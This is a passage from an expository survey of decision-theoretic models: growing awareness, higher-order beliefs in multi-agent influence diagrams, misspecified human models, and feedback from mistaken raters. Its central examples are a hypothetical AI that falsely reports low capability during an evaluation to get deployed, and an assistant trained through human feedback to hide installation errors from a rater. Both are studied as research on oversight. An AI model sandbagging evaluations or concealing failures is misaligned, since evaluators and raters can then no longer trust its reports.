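The methods above compare two finished models. Economists have asked how an agent's probabilities should change when it first thinks of a possibility. Bayes' rule does not determine this change because, as with misspecified agents, it covers only possibilities the agent already considers.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the possibilities out of acts and consequences. A state says what consequence every available act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. Their rule is that the old states keep their relative probabilities. If $\pi$ gives the probabilities before the discovery of a new consequence and $\pi^*$ those after it, then for any old states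 $s$ and $s'$ that the agent thought possible,

$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}=\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')}.$$

When a new act splits the old states, the rule applies to the group of new states that each old state becomes. The agent also keeps its utilities for the old consequences. Karni and Vierø derive the rule for new consequences from axioms about choice. The main axiom is that the agent keeps its earlier ranking of any two acts that have the same result in every new state.

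Suppose the gardening agent thinks a plant is 60% likely to be alive and 40% likely to be dead, then learns about dormancy and gives it a probability of 20%. If dormancy is a wholly new possibility, the rule scales the other two down to 48% and 32%. If dormant plants are instead some of the plants the agent used to call dead, "alive" stays at 60% and the old 40% splits into 20% dormant and 20% dead. The rule permits both results, so the agent has to decide how the new concept relates to the old ones before applying the rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) uses counterexamples by Anna Mahtani to argue that a theory of this first step has to come before any rule for the probabilities.

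The main objection is that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept it for the kind of model Karni and Vierø use, but not for all propositions. They describe someone wondering what film a cinema will show. She considers only thrillers and comedies, and thinks a German film is twice as likely as a French one. Then she realises that the film could be a drama. To extend their example, suppose she gives drama a probability of one half and knows that nine in ten of the dramas on release are French. She should now put French at about 62% and German at 38%. She can keep the old ratio between French and German thrillers, but not the ratio between French and German films overall. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that when awareness grows, there is no clear line between the beliefs this affects and those it doesn't.

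A discovery can also rule out old possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in a later paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe an injured athlete who is sure he can't compete next month without a painkiller and thinks he has an even chance of competing with it. Then he learns that the drug is so addictive that taking it would keep him from competing next month and might end his career. Under their revised rule, only the old states that remain possible keep their relative probabilities. Here only one remains, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule doesn't constrain what he should now believe.

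The theory also doesn't specify how probable the new states are, or how good or bad a new consequence is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either, and that in both cases one can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. In a sequel, Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents who expect to meet consequences they cannot yet imagine and who assign those consequences a utility in advance.

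That reply works for describing a person, who will form a preference about the new outcome and act on it. It helps less in designing a machine, because the designer has to decide how the machine will form that preference. A reader of Wentworth's essay argued that designers should not impose a translation from outside. People often find that something they valued does not exist as they had imagined it, and they have views about how to respond. The reader proposed that an AI learn to respond in the ways people would endorse on reflection. For dormant plants, it could ask the gardener, who would probably say at once that they count as alive. Asking Alice may help less, because she may not know what she wants in place of a peaceful ghost.

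## Agents that hold different models of the same situation

Alice and Bob disagreed about ghosts but expected the same noises. Agents can also expect different things, and each can be wrong about what the other expects. A belief about what another agent believes is a *higher-order belief*. An agent with a false higher-order belief can adopt a harmful goal even if it is right about everything else, because the results of its actions often depend on how other agents respond, and they act on their own models.

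*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) gives an example from baseball. A runner can try to steal the next base. Bob, who manages the pitching team, can order a "pitch-out", a throw that makes a stealing runner easier to catch but puts Bob's team at a disadvantage if the runner stays put. Bob knows that the runner is slow, but he thinks it 80% likely that Alice, the other manager, believes the runner is fast, in which case she would tell him to steal. This is Bob's only mistake. Alice also knows that the runner is slow, and tells him to stay put. If Alice's team is leading, the paper's payoffs and Bob's beliefs give him an expected payoff of 18.8 for a pitch-out and 3.2 for an ordinary pitch. So he should order the pitch-out, and he then loses 10 because there is no steal to stop. Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob does not order the pitch-out, which does not match their payoff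 table.

### Why standard games cannot represent this

A standard game lists the players, their possible actions and their payoffs. Analysts usually assume that every player knows this list, knows that the others know it, and so on without end, so no player can think it is playing a different game.

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi relaxed this assumption by giving each player a *type*, which encodes the player's beliefs and private information about payoffs. Chance draws the types from a probability distribution that all the players know, called the *common prior*. Each player sees its own type and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of the others' types. A type includes beliefs about other players' types, which include further beliefs. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) points out that a type therefore encodes a hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, though analysts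 typically use only the first level.

With a common prior, players can disagree only because they have observed different things. Card players, for example, see different hands but agree on what was in the deck. A common prior cannot represent a player who is sure that the deck has five aces when everyone else knows it has four. It also cannot represent Bob, who thinks there is an 80% chance that the runner is slow and Alice is certain the runner is fast. If Alice is certain of this, she gives that combination a probability of zero, and no single prior can produce both probabilities unless it rules out Bob's type.

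Without a common prior, the modeller specifies each player's beliefs directly, and those beliefs may be inconsistent with one another. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook's statement that consistent sets of beliefs have "measure zero" among all possible sets, so a set chosen at random would almost certainly be inconsistent. This mathematical result does not show how often real agents' beliefs are inconsistent.

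### An AI that mistakes the test

Foxabbott and colleagues build their model around a hypothetical AI that a human is testing. The AI has high capability with probability 10% and low capability otherwise. It knows its capability level and reports either "high" or "low". The human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gains 1 if she deploys it and loses 1 otherwise.

The test is actually about honesty. The human can see the AI's capability for herself. She gains 1 by deploying an honest AI, loses 5 by deploying a dishonest one, and gets 0 by deploying nothing, so she deploys the AI exactly when its report is true.

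However, the AI believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. In its model, the human sees only the report, gains 1 by deploying an AI with low capability and loses 5 by deploying one with high capability. The AI expects her to deploy it whenever it reports "low".

Foxabbott and colleagues do not print the value of each policy to the AI, but it follows from their figures:

| The AI's policy | Subjective value | Objective value |
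|---|---|---|
| Always report "low" | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 |
| Report honestly | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 1 |

The AI always reports "low", expects 1 and gets 0.8 on average, so its shortfall and its loss are both 0.2. The human also does worse, averaging 0.9 instead of the 1 she would get from an honest AI. The paper describes the likely outcome as an AI that hides its high capability but never gets deployed. That happens only in the one case in ten when its capability is high. In the other nine, "low" is true, the human deploys the AI, and the AI sees no sign in the result that it misunderstood the test.

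Under the correction test, the AI's goal of hiding its capability is a derived goal that rests on a false belief. An AI that understood it was being tested for honesty would report honestly, though only because honesty would get it deployed. If it is unsure and gives the honesty test a probability of $q$, lying is worth $1-0.2q$ and honesty is worth $0.8+0.2q$, so it prefers honesty when $q$ exceeds one half.

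The AI has false beliefs about what the human can see and what she wants. Suppose it learns that she can see its capability but still thinks she wants a harmless system. It then expects her to ignore the report, so it has nothing to gain from lying or honesty. Suppose instead it learns that she wants honesty but still thinks she can see only the report. If it also thinks she trusts reports, it expects her to deploy it whatever it says, so it is again indifferent. Correcting either mistake removes the AI's reason to lie, but it has a reason to be honest only if someone corrects both.

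### A set of models that refer to one another

Foxabbott and colleagues extend the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), an influence diagram with decisions and utilities for several agents. An ordinary MAID describes one game that everyone understands correctly. Their *incomplete information MAID* consists of the agents, a set of *subjective models*, and one member of that set that the modeller designates as the *objective model*. Each subjective model $S$ contains a diagram of a game and, for each agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over the whole set of models.

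The evaluation example needs only two models. Let $\mathcal M^H$ be the diagram of the honesty test and $\mathcal M^A$ the diagram of the capability test. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
S^H&=(\mathcal M^H;\ \text{the human is certain of }S^H,\ \text{the AI is certain of }S^A),\\
S^A&=(\mathcal M^A;\ \text{the human is certain of }S^A,\ \text{the AI is certain of }S^A),
\end{aligned}
$$

and $S^H$ is the objective model. Because each model refers to others, these two lines determine beliefs about beliefs to any depth. One can draw them as a tree with the actual game at the root and a branch for each agent's beliefs at every node.

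| Point of view | Which test it is |
|---|---|
| In fact | Honesty |
| The human believes | Honesty |
| The AI believes | Dangerous capabilities |
| The human believes that the AI believes | Dangerous capabilities |
| The AI believes that the human believes | Dangerous capabilities |

The human is right at every level. The AI is wrong about the test and wrong about what the human believes.

The distributions must satisfy a *coherence condition*:

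$$P_i^S\big(\{S' : P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\big)=1\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and model } S.$$

Under this condition, an agent assigns zero probability to any model in which its own beliefs differ from the ones it has. It can be wrong about the test and about everyone else, but it knows what it believes. The condition is standard in game theory but a substantial assumption about a person or a language model.

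If the agents' beliefs came from a common prior $p$, they would also have to satisfy

$$p(S')=\sum_{S}P_i^S(S')\,p(S)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and model } S'.$$

For the AI's beliefs, let $S' = S^H$. The AI assigns $S^H$ probability zero in both models, so the sum is zero and $p(S^H)$ must be zero. But $S^H$ is the true model and the human is certain of it, so no common prior could have produced these beliefs.

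### Beliefs that nobody holds

The AI's model includes a human who thinks she is testing for dangerous capabilities, but no such person exists. Guarino and Ziegler (2025) study this kind of error in general in *Capturing Misalignment*. They use "misalignment" to mean that one agent attributes to another a belief the other does not hold, not that an agent has the wrong goals.

In one example, Ann is certain that it will rain in Paris tomorrow, that Bob agrees with her, that he knows she thinks so, and so on. Bob is just as certain that it will not rain and that Ann agrees with him. A standard model needs four types to represent this: the actual Ann, the actual Bob, the Bob whom Ann imagines and the Ann whom Bob imagines. It treats all four alike, although the last two exist only in Ann's and Bob's minds.

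Guarino and Ziegler therefore start from the *real* types alone. They prove that a set of real types is misaligned if and only if it is not *belief-closed*, meaning that some type in the set assigns positive probability to a type outside it. This makes misalignment much easier to detect, because the analyst need not compare the agents' beliefs level by level. To analyse behaviour, they give each agent a separate structure containing its real types and any *imaginary* types its beliefs require.

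In the evaluation example, the smallest structure for the AI contains the AI and the imaginary human. The smallest structure for the human contains the real human, the AI and the imaginary human, because she cannot represent what the AI thinks without including the imaginary human. She can therefore predict the AI's mistake, but the AI cannot represent the real human who is testing it.

These differences can change what agents do. A theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey rules out purely speculative trade between people who share a prior, under certain assumptions. Guarino and Ziegler find that such trade can occur when the agents' structures differ and contain imaginary types, even under versions of those assumptions adapted to their framework. They concede that an analyst could make the same predictions without separate structures, but could not see why the trade happens.

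### Predicting what the agents will do

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their diagrams are equivalent to a version of extensive-form games, in which a tree shows every possible sequence of moves and marks the positions a player cannot tell apart. Their proof converts each diagram in the hierarchy into a game tree and keeps the agents' beliefs the same. Each policy in one form has a counterpart in the other, with the same expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs. A Nash equilibrium therefore exists if the sets of models and actions are finite and agents remember what they have seen and done.

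They argue, however, that Nash equilibrium predicts behavior poorly here. It requires each agent's policy to be a best response to the others' policies, given that agent's beliefs. The real human is certain that the test is about honesty, so her expected utility does not depend on what she would do in a capability test. Her policy must still specify what she would do in that case, but any choice is consistent with Nash equilibrium, including deploying the AI at random. The AI, however, expects to face this part of her policy. If it expects her to choose at random, it is indifferent between its options, so always reporting "low" is an equilibrium policy.

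An AI that expects random deployment is indifferent between all reports, so honesty and always reporting "high" are equilibrium policies too. Nash equilibrium therefore cannot be used to predict what the AI will report. In these equilibria, the AI also expects the human to act irrationally, since a human with the beliefs the AI attributes to her would deploy it after a "low" report. Even if every AI reported "low", deploying it would earn her $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-5)=0.4$ on average.

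A *Bayesian equilibrium* would exclude the random human, because it requires best responses in every possible state, including states that exist only in an agent's beliefs. But it applies to the stage before the agents have their beliefs, and the diagrams describe only what happens afterwards.

Foxabbott and colleagues instead propose a *recursive best response* for agents whose beliefs about beliefs stop at a finite depth. At the bottom of the hierarchy, the modeller fixes the policies of all agents but one, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. Solving it gives a policy, which replaces that agent's beliefs one level up, and the process repeats until every agent in the actual game has a policy. In the evaluation example it takes three steps:

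1. The AI thinks that the human expects honest reports. A human who expected this, and who was testing for dangerous capabilities, would deploy the AI if and only if it reported "low".
2. The AI's best response to that policy is to always report "low".
3. The real human knows this. Her best response is to deploy the AI if and only if its report is true.

This is the outcome in the table of values. Every agent chooses its best response and expects the others to do the same, except that the first step must start from a policy the modeller has assumed.

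That starting point can change the result. Suppose the probability of high capability were 20%. If the AI thought the human expected honest reports, it would still always report "low". But if it thought she expected every AI to say "low", it would expect her to refuse, because deploying would earn her $0.8\times1+0.2\times(-5)=-0.2$. It would then have no reason to prefer "low". The procedure cannot determine which of these expectations is right.

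It also requires agents to be *open-minded*, meaning that for each combination of observations and options they might face, they give some probability to a model that includes it. It therefore provides no policy for an agent that observes something none of its models includes.

### Other ways to nest one model inside another

*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* had already allowed several agents to reason about the same decision-maker and about what the others know. Gal and Pfeffer extend this approach with a graph in which each node, or "block", is itself a multi-agent influence diagram. Within a block, a variable indicates which block an agent uses to make a decision. For example, they represent Bob's beliefs with one block in which a runner is slow and another in which the runner is fast. The variable gives an 80% chance that Alice decides using the second. Blocks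 can also refer to each other in a circle, so a finite diagram can represent "I think that you think that I think", and so on.

These networks do not assume a common prior, as Gal and Pfeffer say and Bob's beliefs show, although Foxabbott and colleagues describe them as assuming one. A clearer difference is that the networks can represent agents that do not choose their best response. Gal and Pfeffer calculate what each agent should do given its beliefs and, separately, what it will do. They describe a manager who may give in to pressure to follow expert advice, and a company that foresees that placing an advertisement will make it overconfident about sales. The recursive best response assumes that agents make no such errors of choice.

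*Interactive POMDPs* extend the POMDP to several agents by letting each one hold beliefs about models of the others. Foxabbott and colleagues explain that researchers solve them with a similar recursive method, and that a later version lets agents update their beliefs about how the world works as they go. Incomplete information MAIDs also let agents disagree about the structure of the game, such as whether the human can see the AI's capability. But Foxabbott and colleagues describe an evaluation with only a single test, and do not say how an AI would revise its model if the human unexpectedly refused to deploy it.

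### What the modeller has to supply

When there are several agents, the modeller has to describe what each believes about the others, in addition to the actual world and each agent's model of it. No common prior constrains these choices, and Foxabbott and colleagues don't specify where the beliefs come from. A modeller could therefore explain almost any report from the AI afterwards by assuming that the AI had a suitable belief about the human. Guarino and Ziegler face the same problem because the analyst decides which types are real, though they argue that asking the agents could in principle settle which ones are.

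The tree can also grow very quickly. Suppose there are $n$ agents, each always considers $m$ models possible, and the hierarchy has depth $k$. Since agents know their own beliefs, each node below the root needs branches only for the other agents, and the bottom level has

$$nm\,\big((n-1)m\big)^{k-1}$$

decision problems. With three models each and a depth of three, two agents produce 54 of these and five agents produce 2,160. Models that recur keep the description much shorter, as in the evaluation example, where two of them generate an infinite tree. Gal and Pfeffer's networks save space in a similar way, and converting one into a game with Harsanyi's types can make it exponentially larger.

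There is little evidence so far about how well such models predict real systems. Gal and Pfeffer report that one of their networks beat the top programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition without knowing their strategies in advance. This shows that modelling an opponent's reasoning can help in a game whose rules both sides know, but modelling an opponent that has misunderstood the game is harder. Foxabbott and colleagues report no experiments. Language models have misjudged real tests, as in the 2026 incidents, but a researcher could apply the diagrams to such a case only by knowing what the system believed about the test and the people running it. Asking the system may not be enough, because an AI that lies about its capability to get deployed has the same reason to lie about its beliefs.

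## When the person who sets the goal is mistaken about the agent

In Foxabbott and colleagues' example, an AI misunderstood the human testing it, but people can also misunderstand the agents they instruct. A person usually chooses an instruction by predicting what the agent will do with it. If she is wrong about the agent, she may give it a goal she would reject as soon as she saw the result. This can happen even if the agent understands the instruction and is right about its surroundings.

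### The tea and the ladder

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a household robot whose user asks for a cup of tea. She expects good tea but doesn't say so, perhaps because it never occurs to her that the robot might make any other kind. The quickest way to make tea uses poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. She also suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, but she doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

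In the paper's model, a state is a list of the facts that are true, and each action requires some facts, adds some and removes others. The person's model $D^H$ contains what she believes the robot's actions require and do, and $I^H$ is the starting state as she imagines it. The robot has its own versions, $D^R$ and $I^R$, which the paper treats as correct. Let $\mathcal T(\pi,I,D)$ be the final state that plan $\pi$ leads to. The user states the goal $G^H$, that there is tea, but her full goal $G^*$ also includes good leaves. The stated goal is *misaligned* if some plan $\pi$ satisfies

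$$\mathcal T(\pi,I^R,D^R)\supseteq G^H\quad\text{but}\quad \mathcal T(\pi,I^R,D^R)\not\supseteq G^*.$$

In words, the robot could do what she asked without giving her what she wants. This definition doesn't mention her beliefs, so it also covers a user who understands the robot perfectly but forgets to mention the leaves.

Her beliefs matter when the robot tries to work out what she wants. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that her plan would achieve her full goal if the robot were as she imagines it. By simulating the plan in her model, the robot can find the final state she expects, and her goal must lie between what she said and that state:

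$$G^H\subseteq G^*\subseteq \mathcal T(\pi^H,I^H,D^H).$$

The expected state also contains facts she may not care about, such as that the robot used the ladder. Asking her whether tea is all she wants wouldn't help, because she would never think to add that it should contain water. But she can say whether she cares about a particular fact. The robot therefore follows a procedure that the authors first published in a short paper, also called *Goal Alignment* (2023):

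1. If it can't achieve the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. If it can achieve everything in the expected state, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it ranks the unstated facts and asks her about them one at a time.
4. If she wants a fact, the robot adds it to the goal, and gives up if no plan can achieve everything she has confirmed. If she doesn't, it drops the fact and checks whether it can achieve all the others.

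The ranking uses the length of her plan as a clue. Let $C(\pi^H)$ be the number of actions in her plan, and $C(\pi^*_f)$ the number in the shortest plan that, in her model, achieves both the stated goal and the fact $f$. The probability that she wants $f$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H)-C(\pi^*_f)|},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that the robot expects her to plan more efficiently. The experiments set it to 1. Her plan has five actions. Suppose that making tea with the poor leaves takes only two. If all she wanted was tea made with water, her plan would be three actions too long, so water gets a weight of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Good leaves would explain all five actions and get a weight of 1. But so does the use of the ladder, which is why the robot has to ask.

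Using the ladder is the only expected fact that the robot cannot achieve. Once she says she doesn't care about it, the robot can make her good tea in some other way. In ten runs, it asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than 8. This is surprisingly many, because under the paper's formula the robot asks about the ladder first unless there is a tie, and one "no" would then be enough. If the program used the weights above as probabilities, every question would tie. The robot may then have asked the eight questions in random order, which would take 4.5 questions on average to reach the ladder.

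Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the procedure on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one randomly chosen fact from each goal and created a false model of the robot by deleting some of the requirements and effects of its actions.

| Domain | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the others | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3, out of 3–8 possible | 2.7–5.6 s |
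| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1, out of 23 | 0.8–20.3 s |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14, out of 24 and 25 | 0.7–13.3 s |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8, out of 12 | 0.8–8.7 s |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3, out of 55 | 1.1–34.7 s |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything the person expected, so it never needed the ranking. In the other 12, it asked roughly 63% of the possible questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from simulating the person's plan rather than from choosing good questions.

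### When the person specifies a reward

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends this approach to agents that maximise a reward function. It represents what a person wants as a set of *expectations*, which are constraints on how often the agent visits certain states. For example, she may want it to reach the exit and never enter a puddle. A reward function seems adequate to her if every policy she thinks the agent might choose would meet her expectations in her model. It is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal in the agent's model would break one of her expectations.

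Sometimes no reward function can pass both tests. In the paper's example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. Any reward function that seems right to her therefore makes the agent press the unsafe switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function for an agent to discover.

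However, the example only works if she has to reward pressing a switch. In the paper, a reward depends on a state and an action taken there, and the agent cannot act after it reaches an end state, so she cannot reward the safe state directly. If she could, an agent that understood the switches would press the correct one despite her confusion.

The agent in their algorithm knows her model and works backwards from the reward to the expectations that could have led her to choose it. It assumes that she wants it to visit some states and avoid others. If a policy that is optimal in her model passes through a state, she can't want the agent to avoid that state, or she would have chosen a different reward. Similarly, if an optimal policy skips a state, she can't require a visit. Let $\Pi^*$ be the policies that are optimal in her model and $x^\pi(s)$ the frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits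 state $s$. The states she might care about are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{to avoid:}\quad&\{s : x^\pi(s)=0\ \text{for every }\pi\in\Pi^*\},\\
\text{to visit:}\quad&\{s : x^\pi(s)>0\ \text{for every }\pi\in\Pi^*\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent then looks for a policy that satisfies all these possible expectations in its own model. If it can't find one, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict, and repeats this until it finds a policy or shows that none exists. Avoiding states with low rewards would be less reliable, because people may not bother to penalise something they think is impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

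The researchers tested this on five kinds of grid world. In one, the agent can use a movable walkway that the person doesn't know about. In that world, the agent asked an average of 2.2 questions and took 7.7 seconds on a 4-by-4 grid, compared with 14.25 questions and 139 seconds on an 11-by-11 grid. Across all the worlds and sizes, the averages ranged from 1.4 to 14.25 questions and from 3 to 225 seconds.

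An existing query method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The researchers also tried a simplified version of *inverse reward design*, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. This version ran in less than a second, but its policies broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Because it can't make queries and skips the method's usual inference, the comparison mainly shows that querying helps.

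### Planning around the person's mistake

Sometimes a person keeps partial control while the agent works. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, which appeared in 2017, model an AI and a person who have the same reward function but different models of how the world responds to their actions. The AI's model, $\mu_1$, is correct and the person's, $\mu_2$, may be wrong. The AI commits to a policy $\pi_1$, and the person responds with the policy that looks best to her. The AI's policy is therefore worth

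$$u_1\big(\pi_1,\pi_2^B(\pi_1)\big),\qquad \pi_2^B(\pi_1)=\arg\max_{\pi_2}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2),$$

where $u_1$ is the expected utility under $\mu_1$ and $u_2$ the expected utility under $\mu_2$. She maximises subjective value, and the AI plans for the objective value that results.

One of the paper's examples is a car on a motorway with several lanes. Faster lanes are riskier, and the driver overestimates the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the slow, middle and fast lanes are worth 4, 7 and 10 without an accident, and that an accident reduces the value by 100. The chances of an accident are 0%, 1% and 2% respectively, but the driver thinks they are five times as high. She can take over and move to the slow lane, but the effort reduces its value by 3, to 1.

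| Lane the AI chooses | Actual value | Value the driver expects | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 0 | Takes over | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 2 | Leaves it alone | 6 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 | Leaves it alone | 4 |

An AI that assumes the person setting the goal shares its model chooses the fast lane and gets 1. An AI that adopts her false model chooses the slow lane and gets 4. An AI that knows her model is false and plans around her error chooses the middle lane and gets 6.

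Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that an AI that knows the person's model and plans optimally never does worse than one that assumes she shares its own. They also show that this assumption costs at most

$$\frac{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with what the two could achieve if she had the correct model. The norm measures the largest disagreement between the models about any one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. As in the simulation lemma, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. Finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, so they use an approximate algorithm that works backwards from the final step. For each action the person might take, it finds the mixture of AI actions that gives the best result while making her prefer that action.

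In simulations of the motorway and of a world where the pair must find food and maintain a shelter, planning with the person's model did considerably better than assuming she was right. When the penalty for taking over was small, assuming she was right did even worse than adopting her false model, as in the example. As the penalty rose, she intervened less and the results approached the optimum. In the example, a penalty of 5 would be enough to make her leave the fast lane alone.

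These results depend on the AI being right. If the driver's estimates were correct, the middle lane would be worth only 2 and the slow lane 4. The AI would have chosen a bad lane that was just acceptable enough to stop her from intervening.

### What raters think they saw

A related problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a system using people's judgements of its behaviour. These raters can be wrong about what the system has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of the system's behaviour. In the paper's example, an AI assistant has to install a software package, and the rater sees only a log, from which the assistant can hide error messages. If the package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

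Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that success is worth 20, a visible failure −10, a hidden failure −12, and not trying 0. The rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, so she values an empty log at −1.2.

| Policy | Actual average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 5 | 5 |
| Install and hide errors | 4 | 9.4 |
| Don't install | 0 | −1.2 |

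Training on her judgements teaches the assistant to hide errors. To prevent this, she would have to think it at least 83% likely that an empty log hides a failure. In general, if $B$ is the rater's belief about what happened given what she saw, and $G$ is the actual value of a course of events, ordinary training maximises the average of

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B\big(\vec s'\mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s'),$$

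where $\vec s$ is what happened and $\vec O(\vec s)$ is what she saw of it.

Lang and colleagues call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*, because it makes the policy look better by increasing how much the rater overestimates it. The term describes the effect on the rater and doesn't require an intention to deceive. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, where a policy sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, if successful installations normally leave no message and the rater distrusts silence, the assistant may learn to produce long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't best must have at least one of these faults, provided that each course of events always looks the same to her and that the truly best policy doesn't look equally good.

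A developer who knew what the rater believed could correct for those beliefs. The researchers tried this with simulated raters in four toy cases where ordinary training had failed. The correction produced the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those results to luck. In the installation example, a successful attempt leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. The developer can therefore learn from the rater's judgements only her average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives an enormous value to success with hidden errors, and a correspondingly low one to success without them, would fit every judgement she makes.

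Real people also don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead models raters as noticing *features* of behaviour and judging it by adding up the values of the features they think are present. In one of the paper's examples, a rater judges computer code. She might give valid code a score of 1 if it looks clean and −4 if she notices a security vulnerability, so noticing a vulnerability lowers the score by 5. She then gives a score of 1 to code with a vulnerability that she has missed. A system that correctly models her as having missed it can infer that the code's value to her is −4. A system that models her as noticing everything has data in which two pieces of code with the same features have scores of 1 and −4.

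This only works if she notices a vulnerability at least once. Otherwise, any value for vulnerabilities fits her scores, even a positive one. Lang and Forré show more generally that a system can recover her values if combining the features she believes she sees, across all her observations, can reproduce the actual features of every possible behaviour. But the system must also know which vulnerabilities she missed, and it cannot learn that from her.

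### When the agent is wrong about the person's beliefs

These methods mostly assume that the agent or its developers know what the person believes, and none of the experiments involved real people. Lang and Forré relax the assumption with a *covering* model, which can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model of the rater allows. If the feedback determines her values uniquely under the covering model, the system will infer those values correctly without knowing exactly what she believes. However, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity about her values as the true model does. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but have not tested this.

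Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback determines the values uniquely, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause proportionally small errors in the inferred values. The size of the resulting errors depends on how much the feedback reveals about the values. Suppose the code rater thinks a vulnerability is 90% likely, so she gives a score of $1-0.9\times5=-3.5$. A system that assumes she is certain will infer a penalty of 4.5 for a vulnerability instead of 5. But if she thinks it is only 10% likely, her score is 0.5, and a system that assumes 20% will infer a penalty of 2.5. Both assumptions are off by 10 percentage points, but the error in the inferred penalty is five times as large in the second case.

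In the motorway example, the driver overestimates the risk by a factor of five, and the damage depends on the direction of the AI's error about that factor. If the AI thinks the factor is three, it expects her to accept the fast lane, but she takes over and the result is 1. If it thinks the factor is ten, it chooses the slow lane and gets 4, only 2 less than it could have had.

The tea robot's procedure is guaranteed to find a plan that satisfies the user if one exists, but the guarantee depends on a correct model of her beliefs. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks she believes all the leaves in the kitchen are poor. The state it thinks she expects then includes no good leaves, so it never asks about them. Her long plan should suggest that the robot's model is wrong, since she would have no reason to climb a ladder for the same poor leaves. But under the procedure, the robot would treat the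 plan's length as evidence that she cares about the ladder. It would ask about the ladder, she would say it doesn't matter, and the robot could then serve her the poor tea.

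## Telling a false belief from a wrong goal by watching behaviour

The tea robot misjudged what its user wanted because it had a false model of what she believed. Anyone who infers an agent's goal from its actions can make the same mistake, because actions depend on both goals and beliefs.

Suppose an observer sees a drone set a pizza down on a highway. The drone may have mistaken the road for a yard where it wants to deliver the pizza, or it may recognise the road and want the pizza there. Both explanations predict the drop equally well, so seeing it does not change the observer's odds between them.

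Other explanations fall between a false belief and a wrong goal. The first drone below is the one from the earlier calculation. The second is completely uncertain about what is beneath it and has only a weak preference against roads.

| | Probability of a yard | Value of a yard | Value of a road | Expected value of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but misinformed | 99.9% | 10 | −200 | 9.79 |
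| Careless and unsure | 50% | 19.98 | −0.4 | 9.79 |

We cannot tell the drones apart by showing them both more evidence. Each multiplies its probabilities by its values, and both get the same products (9.99 and −0.2). If they also agree on how likely each camera image is over a yard and over a road, they will turn back at the same image.

The two drones behave differently when someone else supplies the probability. Suppose the operator tells both drones that she has drawn the address by lot, with a 10% chance of a yard, and both believe her. Dropping is now worth −179 to the careful drone, so it goes home, and 1.64 to the careless one, so it makes the drop.

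### Any goal fits any behaviour

That test assumes that both drones maximise expected value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this kind of assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function $R$, which represents the agent's goal, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything that affects how the agent acts on its goal, including biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$ looks for a planner and a reward function such that $p(R)=\pi$.

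She cannot find a unique pair, because a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$ can be paired with any reward function. Several very different pairs therefore fit the drone equally well.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Pizzas in yards | Plans well, from a faulty map |
| Nothing | Produces this policy whatever the goal |
| At each moment, the action it is taking | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
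| At each moment, anything but that action | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
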